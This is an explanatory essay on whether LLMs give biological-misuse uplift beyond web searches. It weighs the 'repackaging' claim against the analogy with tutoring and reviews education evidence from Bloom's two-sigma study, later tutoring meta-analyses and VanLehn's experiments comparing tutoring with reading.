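# Tutoring, textbooks and AI uplift: what education research shows about explaining information that already exists

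## The claim that AI only repackages information, and the comparison with tutoring

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on very large collections of text, that answer questions, summarise documents and hold conversations in ordinary language. Since 2023, governments, AI companies and biosecurity researchers have argued over whether LLMs could help people with little scientific training to cause harm with biology. A common objection, referred to here as the repackaging claim, is that a model learns from text people have already written, so it can only restate information that anyone could find without it, and therefore gives its user no added ability.

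A common reply to the claim that AI only repackages information is to compare AI with a tutor. A tutor seldom tells a student anything that isn't in the textbook, yet most people expect a tutored student to learn more than one who has only the book. If explaining known facts helps the student, it might help the user of a model too. Education researchers have spent decades measuring how tutors and textbooks affect learning, and more recently they have run trials of AI tutors, so the reply can be tested against evidence.

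### The repackaging claim and its holders

NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024) states the claim most plainly. It is a white paper by staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which the US Congress set up, and does not necessarily represent the Commission's official position. The staff judged that LLMs did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon because the models offered nothing "beyond what is already available on the internet". They wrote that a user might get a technical fact from a model quickly, but that the fact is already in published papers, and the laboratory work that follows takes hands-on training that a model cannot give. Later that year, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) similarly wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that much or all of the information is open to anyone with "above average search capabilities".

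In *AI and Biorisk*, Stephanie Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology listed where a beginner can already learn the relevant science: high-school biology courses, a student competition in biological engineering that more than 75,000 people have entered, certificate programmes for factory technicians, and free online videos. She concluded that the barrier to scientific information is not high, even for beginners. But she wrote that users without a chatbot have to find sources, choose between them and combine them into a plan, and that a chatbot might take over part of that work. On the evidence of late 2023, she found it unclear whether a chatbot did this better than a web search.

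*Propaganda or Science*, a blog post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, gives the clearest version of the logic behind the claim. The post attacks the evidence behind proposals to ban powerful open-source models. Under its "Principle of Substitution", anyone who wants to restrict models should first show that the models provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere. 1a3orn argues that there is no point in stopping a model from explaining gunpowder when an encyclopedia will do it, and that a model does not contribute to the danger if another source can replace it "with only a little inconvenience".

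Careful proponents of the claim that AI only repackages information accept that models are convenient. The NSCEB staff listed compiling information and summarising existing knowledge among the things a model could do for an amateur. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that warnings of this kind oversimplified what it takes to make such a weapon, and DailyAI reported his objection alongside the concession that a model might save "a bit of time" over a search engine. According to excerpts in the LessWrong post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, one team of participants in a study by the policy research organisation RAND (2024) said that its model "just saves time" and that a paper would have given them 90 percent of what they needed. At its strongest, then, the claim is that models save time without making people more capable, because a determined person would put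 up with a slower search and reach the same result.

This matters a lot for policy. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, cites the NSCEB and RAND findings as grounds for holding off on regulation. It calls a ban on open-source models a severe overreaction to a risk that experts had since judged to be smaller.

These statements combine a finding about particular models with an argument that would apply to any model. The NSCEB staff wrote "at this time", and Batalis restricted her analysis to the tools of autumn 2023, so newer models can overturn the finding. But the staff's reason, that the information is not new, would apply equally to a far better model, as long as everything in its output was already in print somewhere. The comparison with tutoring is a response to this broader argument.

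### Uplift, and what to compare it with

People who say that AI only repackages information are surely right that the useful question is what a model adds. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a review of the published research, uses the related term "marginal risk" for the extra risk a model brings relative to the tools people already have.

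An early exercise shows why the comparison is needed. Three small groups of students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to obtain dangerous biological material, and got a worrying amount of information. The researchers concluded that LLMs would make such material widely accessible. But as Peppin and colleagues point out, the study had no baseline, such as similar students spending the hour on a search engine, so it could not show whether the chatbots had provided anything that the web would not have.

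The remedy is an internet-only control, a comparison group that may use the web but not the AI system. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the web is used because it is the most easily accessible alternative to the model. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical task. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a model. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and the difference between the two groups' scores is the uplift on that task. RAND's study, which had a similar design and 45 participants, found no significant difference between the groups, while Anthropic, testing newer models, reported much higher scores for the group with the model.

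The difference between the groups shows the model's effect only if the groups were alike to begin with. If participants chose for themselves whether to use the model, the more motivated or experienced ones might choose it more often, and their better plans would partly reflect that motivation or experience. Random assignment prevents this by leaving the choice to chance. Motivation, prior knowledge and other traits then differ between the groups only by chance, and those differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. RAND assigned its participants randomly. With only eight or ten people, random assignment can easily put the two most able in the same group.

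Even when people are assigned to groups at random, the result depends on what the comparison group had. 1a3orn raised this issue in response to an early statement by Anthropic that its models could help a bad actor more than internet access alone. 1a3orn asked whether the advantage would remain if the person also had biology textbooks or a subscription to some academic journals, and whether the experts who spent more than 150 hours questioning the model had spent as long searching the web. A model that beats a quick web search might be no better than an afternoon of careful reading in a library. Peppin and colleagues also note that none of the groups in RAND's study had a model without the internet, so the study did not measure how well a model could replace the web.

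Studies of tutoring raise the same difficulty. If tutored students outscore classmates who got no extra teaching, the gap might come from the tutor's explanations, but also from the additional hours of study or from facts that only the tutored students were given. A fairer test uses a content control, in which the comparison group gets a text with the same information and the same time to read it. An internet-only control is looser. The web may well contain everything the model can provide, but people in the control group get only what they manage to find, and finding it may be a good part of the task.

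### The tutoring reply

The claim that AI only repackages information has two answers that are easy to confuse. One denies that all the information was already available. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that when the company first raised biological risks in 2023, sceptics said all the necessary information was on Google. He answers that this was never true, because certain key steps and a good deal of practical know-how cannot be found there, and that by the end of 2023 models were already going beyond Google on some steps. Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. 1a3orn complained that Anthropic, in its 2023 statements, published its conclusions but withheld the data.

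Those who compare AI to tutoring reply that, even if every fact is public, people may still do better when someone explains the facts to them. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, gave an early account of how this could work in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). He named three things that a model can do and a search engine cannot: combine knowledge from many sources, explain complex material in terms that suit a non-expert, and point out considerations that the user did not know to ask about. He grouped these under teaching, but left open whether the models of the day taught any better than a search engine, and asked for studies that would measure the difference.

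Anthropic's September 2025 post also says that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material. A sufficiently advanced model might give real-time help to someone who runs into difficulty partway through a complex and unfamiliar process, which a website cannot do. Amodei writes that his concern goes beyond "fixed or static knowledge" to a model that walks an average person through a long process that might otherwise go wrong, much as tech support helps a non-technical person fix a computer, but over weeks or months. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center similarly describes the most immediate danger as models lowering barriers by helping users search the literature, reason through procedures and troubleshoot.

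Tech support resembles tutoring, but a technician wants the computer to work by the end of the call, whereas a tutor wants the student to manage alone next time. Explicit comparisons of AI to a tutor appear mostly in informal debate. For example, a reply under 1a3orn's post likened the best models to cheap domain experts that people could use as tutors.

These passages describe two different services. The first is integration, which means selecting, combining and ordering existing information for a particular reader and task, as when someone adapts several sources for a beginner. A good textbook author does this too, for an imagined reader. The second is interaction, in which the explainer responds to what the learner says or does, as when helping someone who is stuck. A book cannot do this. Sandbrink's account relies more on integration and Amodei's more on interaction. The tutoring reply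 could be right about one of them and wrong about the other.

### Something, a lot, or enough

People who use the tutoring comparison often switch between three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that explaining existing information can add something to what a person can do, a stronger one is that it adds a lot, and the strongest is that it adds enough to change the risk of serious harm. An example of a tutor who helped a student establishes the weakest claim and refutes the view that repackaging information cannot, in principle, add anything, but it doesn't show how much explanation adds or whether it changes that risk.

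The sceptics dispute different parts of the argument. Someone who says that a model saves a bit of time accepts that it adds something but doubts that it adds much. Lentzos and colleagues would question whether even a large gain would be dangerous, because in their reading of past weapons programmes the hard part was the long trial and error of handling living organisms.

To say whether a gain is "a lot", one needs a scale that works across different tests. Education researchers use the effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD) of scores:

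effect size = (average of tutored group − average of comparison group) ÷ SD

The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the comparison group averages 60 points on a test, with an SD of 10, and the tutored group averages 70, the effect size is 1. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect size can also be converted into a rank. The table shows where an average student would rank in the comparison group after improving by each effect size.

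| Effect size (SD) | Score on the example test | Percentile in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50th |
| 0.37 | 63.7 | 64th |
| 1 | 70 | 84th |
| 2 | 80 | 98th |

The bottom row shows the gain that made tutoring famous after the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported it in 1984. Two studies can report different effect sizes for the same improvement, because an effect size is the gain divided by the spread of scores in the group tested. A gain of five points is half an SD where scores vary widely (an SD of 10) and a full SD where students score much alike (an SD of 5).

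An effect size describes the average person, but the risk of serious harm depends on the few who reach a very high level of skill. Suppose that only people who would score 90 or more on the example test can do a certain task. About 1 person in 740 in the comparison group could do it. If everyone's score rose by 0.37 SD, roughly 1 in 230 could, and if it rose by a full SD, about 1 in 44 could. A modest average gain can therefore triple the number of people who succeed, even though more than 99 in 100 still can't do the task.

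That arithmetic holds only if the test measures what actually stops people. The second rule in 1a3orn's post, the "Blocker Principle", is that one should have evidence that missing information is a significant obstacle. The chief obstacle to making nuclear weapons is getting refined uranium, which better physics teaching does not provide. Peppin and colleagues argue similarly that information is typically an early stage in a biological process that also requires materials, equipment and specialist training, and they know of no study that connects better access to information with success at the later stages. Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They conclude from dialogues with three 2024 models that such systems can already guide motivated users, and they think others have overrated the know-how that supposedly cannot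 be written down. But such dialogues do not show how far the same user would have got with a search engine.

Amodei describes another gap between ability and risk, which he calls the best objection he knows. A model may be able to help people carry out an attack, but they may never use it for that. He suggests that most would-be attackers may lack the patience for a process that takes months, even with an AI guiding them through it. He thinks this protection is too flimsy to rely on, since motives can change and some terrorists have been very patient.

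## Bloom's two-sigma result and later estimates of what tutoring achieves

The best-known figure for tutoring's effect comes from Benjamin Bloom's 1984 essay *The 2 Sigma Problem*. Bloom, of the University of Chicago, wrote that the average pupil with a good tutor scored about two standard deviations (or "sigmas", after the statistician's symbol) above the average pupil in an ordinary class. He thought tutoring too expensive for most societies to offer every child, so he asked researchers to look for ways of teaching a whole class that worked as well.

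Paul von Hippel, a public affairs professor at the University of Texas at Austin, re-examined Bloom's evidence in *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024). He points out that a gain of two standard deviations is more than twice the test-score gap between children poor enough to get free school lunches and children who pay full price. In middle and high school, it amounts to about five years of learning.

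### The experiments behind the essay

Bloom relied on experiments that two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, ran for their dissertations. The essay's famous graph, which shows a bell curve for each of three kinds of teaching, was drawn by hand as an illustration and did not plot their data. Burke never published his dissertation, but Anania published hers, so readers can see exactly what she did.

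Anania's *The Influence of Instructional Conditions on Student Learning and Achievement* (1983) reports an experiment with all the pupils in grades 4, 5 and 8 at one parochial school in a middle-income part of Chicago. The fourth and fifth graders learned probability and the eighth graders learned cartography. She picked these topics because the pupils had never studied them and each lesson built on the one before. She randomly assigned pupils to an ordinary class, a mastery-learning class or tutoring. Every group had eleven 40-minute lessons over three weeks and then took a final test.

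In the ordinary class, the teacher taught everyone together and gave a quiz each week. Pupils learned their scores and moved on to the next topic regardless. The mastery class had essentially the same lessons, but pupils who scored below 80 percent on the quiz got extra help with what they had missed and then took a new version. Mastery learning repeats this cycle until students reach a set score. The tutored pupils went through the same cycle with a pass mark of 90 percent, and undergraduates training as teachers taught all their lessons. Anania wanted a tutor for every pupil but could not find enough, so in grades 4 and 5 each tutor taught three pupils.

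The table shows the average final scores, in percent. The effect sizes are the differences from the ordinary class, divided by that class's SD.

| Grade and topic | Pupils per tutor | Ordinary class (SD) | Mastery class | Tutored group | Effect of mastery learning | Effect of tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, probability | 3 | 48.1 (17.1) | 58.5 | 78.2 | 0.61 | 1.77 |
| 5, probability | 3 | 52.6 (15.6) | 72.8 | 84.8 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
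| 8, cartography | 1 | 49.2 (16.4) | 67.1 | 81.1 | 1.10 | 1.95 |

Across the three grades, tutoring produced an average gain of 1.9 SD and mastery learning 1.0 SD, close to Bloom's round figures. The two-sigma result was therefore real but imprecise. Anania had only about 20 tutored pupils in each grade, so chance alone could move any of the tutoring effects by roughly 0.7 SD in either direction. The differences between grades are too small to show whether one-to-one tutoring was better than sharing a tutor with two classmates.

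### Splitting the two sigmas

The mastery class makes it possible to separate the tutor's contribution from that of the quizzes and corrections. Using both dissertations, von Hippel puts the gain from mastery learning at about 1.1 SD, which leaves a little under half of the total for tutoring:

2.0 (tutoring plus correction and retesting) − 1.1 (correction and retesting in a class) = 0.9

Bloom acknowledged that the tutored pupils also had corrections and retests, but he dismissed this problem, writing that "the need for corrective work under tutoring is very small". Anania's quiz results contradict that claim. The tutored pupils' average score rose between the first quiz and the retest by 11 percentage points in week one, 20 in week two and 30 in week three.

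Her data also allow a rough check on the figure of 0.9 obtained by subtraction. Pupils took the first quiz after four lessons, before any correction or retesting. On that quiz, the tutored pupils outscored the ordinary class by 0.37 SD in grade 4, 0.93 in grade 5 and 1.44 in grade 8, an average of 0.91. The close match is partly luck, because the three grades differ widely and a procedural problem had cut the fourth graders' tutoring time that week. But the quiz results do suggest that tutors were helping a good deal before the retests began.

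Even the remaining 0.9 SD reflects more than having someone to talk to. The tutored pupils had to reach 90 percent on their quizzes, compared with 80 percent for the mastery class, and Anania cites an earlier experiment in which a stricter pass mark led to higher final scores. Burke estimated that correction and retesting gave his tutored pupils about an hour more teaching a week than the ordinary class. Unlike the classroom teachers, the tutors were also trained to give hints, summarise often, work step by step, ask leading questions and praise progress. An instructor watched Anania's tutors twice a week, and Anania excluded three pupils whose tutors kept coming unprepared or not coming at all, so her figures describe tutors who did the job properly.

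Subtracting the mastery class's whole gain may understate the effect of tutoring, however, because that class received some tutoring too. Anania's mastery pupils got their corrective help individually, mostly from the same undergraduates who were tutoring the other group.

An older experiment that Anania describes avoids most of these complications. In 1972, Bausell, Moody and Walzl had college students teach the same short unit to a class and, separately, to individual pupils. The college students had no special training in teaching the unit, and every pupil got 30 minutes of instruction in total. The pupils taught individually scored significantly higher. This is better evidence than Bloom's that individual teaching itself helps, because the teachers, material and time were the same for both groups.

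### Narrow tests and broad tests

Anania's and Burke's final tests covered only what the pupils had studied for three weeks. Scores on such a test are much easier to raise than scores on a general mathematics exam, where most questions would have nothing to do with probability. The pupils also started from zero, and No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading* points out that beginners improve quickly at first and then slow down, so nobody should expect another two SDs from the next eleven lessons. The pupils took the test at the end of the three weeks, so it did not measure how much they would remember a year later.

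Two years before Bloom's essay, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 65 tutoring studies. Von Hippel reports that they found an average effect of 0.33 SD. The average was 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the researchers and 0.27 SD on broader standardized tests. Only one of the 65 studies, a 1972 dissertation with 32 tutored students, found an effect of two SDs.

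The figure of 0.84 is close to the 0.9 left over from Bloom's two sigmas, so without the retesting, Anania and Burke got about the same effect from tutoring as other researchers did on narrow tests. Bloom mistakenly presented the result of a whole package, measured on a specialised test, as the effect of tutoring in general. His own essay lists a much lower figure, 0.40 SD, for what he called "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring", but von Hippel found that in Bloom's source that figure was for tutoring as a whole.

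The right test depends on the learner's goal. A school wants its pupils to be better at mathematics generally, so the broad tests are the right guide. Someone who needs to understand one unfamiliar task is more like Anania's pupils, and a good explainer might help them by considerably more than a quarter of an SD. Some caution is needed, though, because a researcher who writes both the lessons and the test can end up testing exactly what the tutors emphasised. This is less of a worry in Anania's experiment, because the classroom teachers had the same objectives, outlines and practice sheets as the tutors.

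Later averages are close to the 1982 one. In 2020, Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan combined 96 randomised studies and found an average effect of 0.37 SD. None of the studies reached two SDs. The National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford programme that studies tutoring, reports an average of about 0.29 SD from an analysis of 96 randomised trials, which may be a later version of the same work. A third of an SD is large for education research, where most things schools try produce effects of 0.1 SD or less.

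"Tutoring" covers very different services, as two programmes in Chicago show. Between 2008 and 2012, the city's school district was one of four that bought private tutoring for disadvantaged students. Students averaged half an hour a week with a tutor, who usually worked with several children at once, according to von Hippel's summary of an evaluation by Carolyn Heinrich and colleagues. Scores rose only in Chicago, by 0.06 SD.

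Some of Chicago's most disadvantaged high schools later hired another provider, Saga Education. Its tutors had 100 hours of training before the school year and met the same two students for 45 minutes every day. Each session began with warm-up problems, followed by work chosen for those students and a short quiz. Jonathan Guryan and colleagues found in 2021 that this raised mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37 SD, which doubled or tripled what students normally learned in a year. Saga cost $3,500 to $4,300 per student a year, compared with $1,100 to $2,000 for the earlier programme.

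### How reliably tutoring helps

An average of a third of an SD can include programmes that help enormously and others that do nothing, and the largest meta-analysis so far suggests that effects do vary widely. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combined 265 randomised trials of tutoring for school pupils. The average effect was 0.42 SD, but the prediction interval, the range in which another programme's effect would be expected to fall, ran from −0.31 to 1.16.

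If the interval is the usual 95 percent one and true effects follow a bell curve, then roughly one programme in eight would leave its pupils worse off than if they had carried on as normal, and about one in sixteen would raise scores by more than one SD. The individual estimates vary even more. The highest 2.5 percent range from 2.24 to 8.06 SD, so results above two sigma do occur, but effects that large are hard to accept as a guide to tutoring in general. Leaving out the top and bottom 2.5 percent of estimates lowers the average only slightly, to 0.38 SD.

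Much of the variation is associated with programme size. Kraft and colleagues found an average effect of 0.55 SD in trials that assigned fewer than 100 pupils to tutoring, 0.32 for 100 to 399 pupils, 0.25 for 400 to 999, and 0.14 for 1,000 or more. Almost 60 percent of the trials were in the smallest group, so the overall average mostly describes small programmes. For American programmes evaluated with standardized tests, the averages were 0.21 SD with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 with 1,000 or more. The last figure is uncertain because it is based on at most nine trials.

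Kraft and colleagues tested several explanations, some of which suggest that the small trials overstated the effect of tutoring. Trials in peer-reviewed journals had an average effect of 0.45 SD, against 0.22 for working papers and reports, as one would expect if journals preferred striking results. But other checks for selective publication found little evidence of it, and the unreviewed papers also tended to be newer. The choice of pupils may also have inflated the small trials' results. Nearly nine in ten studies looked at programmes for low-performing pupils, whose scores vary less than those of pupils in general, so the same gain is larger when measured in SDs. This would affect small programmes more if they select their pupils more tightly, as they may.

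Larger programmes may also have had smaller effects because they offered less intensive tutoring. Programmes with 100 to 399 pupils planned an average of 39 hours of tutoring, while those with more than 1,000 planned 27 and used one-to-one tutoring less often. Adjusting for observed differences in design, subject and testing reduced the link between size and effect by roughly 30 percent. Programmes that met at least three times a week during the school day, in groups of three or fewer and with a set curriculum, lost less of their effect as they grew. This suggests that large programmes can be effective, though keeping them so takes money and organisation.

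### Tutoring after the pandemic

After the Covid-19 school closures, governments paid for tutoring on a much larger scale to help pupils catch up. Kraft and colleagues review several evaluations of these programmes. None used random assignment; they compared tutored pupils with similar pupils or tracked scores over time. Across eight American districts with more than 12,000 participating students, the average effects were 0.03 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in reading, too small to distinguish from zero. Nashville's programme grew to more than 4,000 students and raised reading scores by 0.09 SD, but it did not raise mathematics scores. Britain's National Tutoring Programme raised scores by 0.06 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in English for pupils in years 3 to 6, but had no effect in years 10 and 11. The auditor-general of Victoria, Australia, found no significant gain from the state's tutoring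 scheme.

Results from randomised trials have been similarly modest. One of the largest trials is the Personalized Learning Initiative, run by the University of Chicago Education Lab and the research organisation MDRC. In early 2024, UChicago News' *UChicago Education Lab study finds in-school, high-dosage tutoring leads to meaningful math* reported large gains in mathematics among about 2,000 students. The next results covered more than 20,000 students in the 2023–24 school year, about 9,000 of whom had been assigned to tutoring. According to The Hechinger Report, the students assigned to tutoring gained only one or two months of extra learning, which is between 0.04 and 0.07 SD by a common rule of thumb that one SD equals 27 months.

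UChicago Education Lab's *PLI Interim Report* (2025) is more positive than those figures might suggest. It concludes that tutoring significantly improved learning on average and that every kind of programme in the trial had positive effects, but that students got far less tutoring than they needed for the full benefit. Education Week (2025) described the same shortfall in two trials with younger children, one of early reading with 270 pupils and one of early mathematics with about 1,000. Neither programme raised scores overall. The children got only 30 to 36 percent of the recommended sessions, partly because tutoring could not start until November, after the schools had assessed everyone.

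Low attendance affects how these results should be read, because researchers usually count every pupil who was offered tutoring, including those who hardly ever met a tutor. That is the right method for a school district deciding whether to pay for a programme, but it is less informative about how much an hour of explanation helps a child who gets it. Missed sessions don't fully explain the small gains, however, since Nashville found tutors and got students to attend often, and its gains were still small.

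Some recent results are more positive. In 2024–25, the school district in Oakland, California, gave one-to-one reading lessons by video to children in kindergarten, first and second grade who were behind (CRPE, *Virtual 1:1 Literacy Tutoring in Oakland Unified School District*, 2025). The average child had about 18 hours of lessons over the year and gained 1.3 extra months of learning in phonics, according to CRPE's *Literacy Tutoring in Oakland Unified School District*. That study was not a randomised experiment. Education Week (2026) reported encouraging results for Chapter One, a programme in which part-time tutors give lessons of five to ten minutes. Short lessons may be easier for schools to keep up than the long sessions that many programmes plan but fail to deliver.

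Tutoring can also work with less of the tutor's time. K-12 Dive reported on a University of Chicago Education Lab trial with more than 4,000 students in Chicago and New York. Students who alternated between a tutor and educational software learned as much mathematics as those who had a tutor every time, with half as many tutors and at two-thirds of the cost. In that programme, at least, well-designed practice could replace much of the conversation with a tutor.

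Tutoring helps more often than not, and a small, well-run programme has a good chance of helping a lot. A large programme may do little, either because pupils miss sessions or because the benefit was smaller than the early trials suggested. Matthew Kraft, who led the Nashville study and the meta-analysis, told The Hechinger Report that researchers needed to "recalibrate" their expectations.

### What the comparison groups were doing

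Nashville's results may also have been small because students without tutors were getting other help. Tutoring often took place in a period that the schools set aside for individual work. Chalkbeat's *Nashville students aren’t benefiting much from tutoring, new study shows* (2024) reports that students without a tutor might spend that period in a small group with a teacher or practising with software that adjusted to their level. Tutoring had to work better than these alternatives to show any gain, and the same tutoring might look very effective if compared with no extra help.

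A problem with almost all of this research is that the comparison group is in school, with a teacher who has chosen the material, put it in order, explained it and answered at least some questions. Anania's tutored pupils scored two SDs above an ordinary class that already had all of this help.

None of these comparisons measures how much better a person does with a tutor than with a book, which is the comparison the tutoring reply depends on. Kraft and colleagues left out studies in which a book or computer program gave individual instruction without a human tutor. They also left out adults and college students, and about half of their trials tested reading lessons for children in the first years of school, so their learners were very different from a motivated adult with a technical text.

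Tutoring's gain over a book could be larger than its gain over a class, because a book cannot adapt when a reader is confused. It could also be smaller, because a reader can reread a hard page as often as necessary, while the pupils in Anania's ordinary class had to move on to the next topic whether or not they had understood the last one. Researchers need experiments with a content control to find out.

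## Tutoring against reading when the content is the same

*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven experiments with university students in which those who were tutored and those who read were meant to cover the same material. These experiments come closer than any classroom trial to the comparison that the tutoring reply depends on.

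The researchers tested what they called the interaction hypothesis, which predicts that students learn more from talking one-to-one with a tutor, human or computer, than from less interactive instruction covering the same content. When they began in 1999, they took the hypothesis for granted and mainly wanted to compare two computer tutors. They added human tutors and a written text as benchmarks, expecting the humans to do best and the text worst.

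### How the researchers turned dialogue into text

The students answered questions in qualitative physics, which explains forces and motion in words instead of equations. In one question, a light car collides head-on with a massive truck, and students had to say which vehicle experiences the greater force and which undergoes the greater change in motion. (The forces are equal, but the car's motion changes more because it has less mass.) Students have stubborn misconceptions about this subject, such as the belief that heavier objects exert more force, and the researchers thought conversation would be especially good at correcting them.

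In most of the experiments, every student typed a short essay in answer to each question, did something to improve it, and then read a model answer. Only the middle step differed between groups. Some students discussed their essays with a physics instructor, usually by typed messages. The instructors were told to draw the answer out of the student and not to lecture. The main instructor, a retired professor, had already tutored trial students for about 170 hours.

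Other students worked with one of the two computer tutors. Why2-Atlas looked for a missing point or a misconception in the essay and led the student through a series of prepared questions about it. Why2-AutoTutor, which had an animated face and a synthetic voice, gave hints and prompts, then stated the point if the student still hadn't made it. Both programs are much older than LLMs and often failed to recognise a correct answer.

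The remaining students read short written lessons, which the researchers made by rewriting the main line of questioning from Why2-Atlas as prose. For example, a question about which way gravity pulls on a pumpkin became a statement that gravity pulls it downward. The software did not analyse these students' essays. They read a lesson for every flaw the researchers had anticipated, whether or not it appeared in their own essay, and then revised what they had written.

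Nobody can script a human tutor this tightly, so the researchers used a statistical measure of how similar two texts are in meaning to check what the tutors had covered. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The human tutors' words scored between 0.66 and 0.71 against the other three kinds of teaching, about the same as the two programs scored against each other. The tutors therefore seem to have covered broadly the same content, but a measure of overall similarity could easily miss a single sentence that cleared up a student's confusion.

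The table summarises the seven experiments. "Intermediate" students had taken introductory college physics, or were taking it and had sat the first midterm, while "novices" had never taken it.

| Experiment | Students | What the readers had | Tutors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 intermediates | Lessons written for intermediates | Human (typed), both programs | No reliable difference |
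| 2 | 67 intermediates | Ordinary textbook | AutoTutor | Tutor ahead by 1.02 SD; textbook no better than no instruction |
| 3 | 62 intermediates | Lessons written for intermediates | AutoTutor | No reliable difference |
| 4 | 54 novices | Lessons written for intermediates | Human (typed and spoken) | Tutors ahead by 0.80 SD (typed) and 1.64 SD (spoken) |
| 5 | 84 novices | Lessons written for intermediates, fewer questions | Human (spoken), both programs | No reliable difference overall; spoken tutoring ahead by 0.69 SD among low scorers |
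| 6 and 7 | 167 novices | Lessons written for novices | Both programs | No reliable difference on most measures |

### Students who had already taken physics

Experiment 1 began with 98 students. Six dropped out and equipment failure spoiled the data of another six, which left 86 to analyse. Their average on a multiple-choice test rose from 65 to 77 percent, with similar gains in every group. After adjustment for what students knew at the start, the readers scored 79 percent, the Why2-Atlas group 78, the group with human tutors 77 and the AutoTutor group 76. The readers also had the highest average essay scores, but the differences between groups were not reliable there either.

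The groups tied, but with about 20 students in each, the experiment can't exclude a small benefit from conversation with a human tutor. Going by the standard errors in the paper, human tutoring could have been anywhere from 8 percentage points worse than the text to 3 points better, and 3 points is about a quarter of an SD. A benefit anywhere near Bloom's two SDs would have been obvious.

The readers were also much quicker, taking about an hour for the ten questions. Students with human tutors worked for two hours and spent another two and a half waiting for the tutor to type. Those with computer tutors worked for between two and a half and three hours. Two problems may have weakened the tutoring. The long waits may have broken the students' concentration, and Why2-Atlas could not yet analyse essays on half of the questions, so on those it took every student through all of its dialogues.

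The result puzzled the researchers because students in earlier studies of computer literacy had learned more from AutoTutor than from textbooks. So in Experiment 2 they replaced the written lessons with passages covering the same principles from a standard textbook, Paul Hewitt's *Conceptual Physics*. A third group got no instruction. This time the tutored students scored 73 percent after adjustment, while the textbook readers and the untaught students both scored 61 percent. The difference between AutoTutor and the textbook was 1.02 SD. Essay test scores also favored AutoTutor, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

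Students who read the textbook for 80 minutes showed no detectable gain on the multiple-choice test. They had all already read similar books for a physics course and taken exams on them, so they may have had little left to learn from reading more of the same kind of material.

VanLehn and colleagues then considered whether conversation might produce deeper or longer-lasting knowledge than reading, a difference that an immediate test on similar problems would not detect. In Experiment 3 they compared AutoTutor with the written lessons again, using half as many questions, and added a second round of testing a week later and some essay questions less like the ones students had practised. No single measure showed a reliable difference.

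This tie is less convincing than the one in Experiment 1. The AutoTutor students scored 6 points higher on the multiple-choice test, both immediately and a week later. That is a little over a third of a standard deviation, about the effect of tutoring compared with ordinary schooling, and an experiment with 62 students would often fail to detect an effect of that size. The AutoTutor students also did better on 14 of 17 measures. The researchers found that pattern statistically significant, but their test assumes the measures are independent, and these all came from the same students. They concluded that the tutor may have had a very small advantage. The AutoTutor students also spent longer on the questions, 61 minutes against 41.

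### Students who had not

Everyone in the earlier experiments already knew some physics. Someone who knows the equation for force can work out a confusing sentence about force without help, and some of the students may just have been recalling things they had once known. In Experiment 4, the researchers gave the same questions and written lessons to novices, who first spent about half an hour reading a ten-page introduction and were not allowed to look back at it afterwards.

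Here the tutored students clearly outscored the readers. Adjusted multiple-choice scores were 74 percent for students who spoke with a human tutor, 66 percent for those who typed to one, and 57 percent for those who read. Spoken tutoring beat reading by 1.64 SD, near Bloom's figure, and typed tutoring beat it by 0.80 SD.

These numbers have several weaknesses. Five of the 25 students assigned to typed tutoring dropped out, as did three of the 17 assigned to spoken tutoring, whereas all 20 readers finished. The dropouts had started with the same average score as those who stayed, but they may have been less patient or less keen, in which case losing them would make tutoring look more effective than it was. The study used only one tutor, who was highly practised. The researchers analysed the essay test only for the typed group and the readers, and found no reliable difference between them.

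Time could also matter, since the spoken group worked for 167 minutes on average and the readers for 85. VanLehn and colleagues doubt that it explains the result, because the typed group worked even longer (209 minutes, not counting the waits) and learned less than the spoken group. Some tutored students also ran out of time and skipped a few questions, which should have lowered their scores.

Experiment 5 shortened the training to five questions so that students could finish in one session, and nobody dropped out. The human tutors now worked by telephone. Across all students, the four groups did not differ reliably. The researchers then split the students by their scores on the first test. Among the low scorers, the nine who received spoken tutoring beat the eleven who read by 0.69 SD on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had made the same kind of split in the other experiments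 and found nothing, so this result could easily be luck, although it agrees with Experiment 4.

VanLehn and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the tutors helped novices more than the text did. The tutors may have explained things that the lessons took for granted, such as how to analyse horizontal and vertical motion separately, which a physics student learns early but a novice may never have met. The tutored students may also have paid closer attention, because a bored student can skim a text but would be rude to ignore a tutor's question. Finally, students may learn more from attempting each step of an argument and being corrected than from seeing the step already done.

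If the tutors were explaining missing background, then tutored students and readers did not get the same content in the experiment where tutoring did better. That would be a serious flaw in a test of the interaction hypothesis, which is only about dialogue. It matters less for the argument about repackaged information, because the missing background was available in any introductory physics book, and the tutor's contribution was to notice which piece each student lacked.

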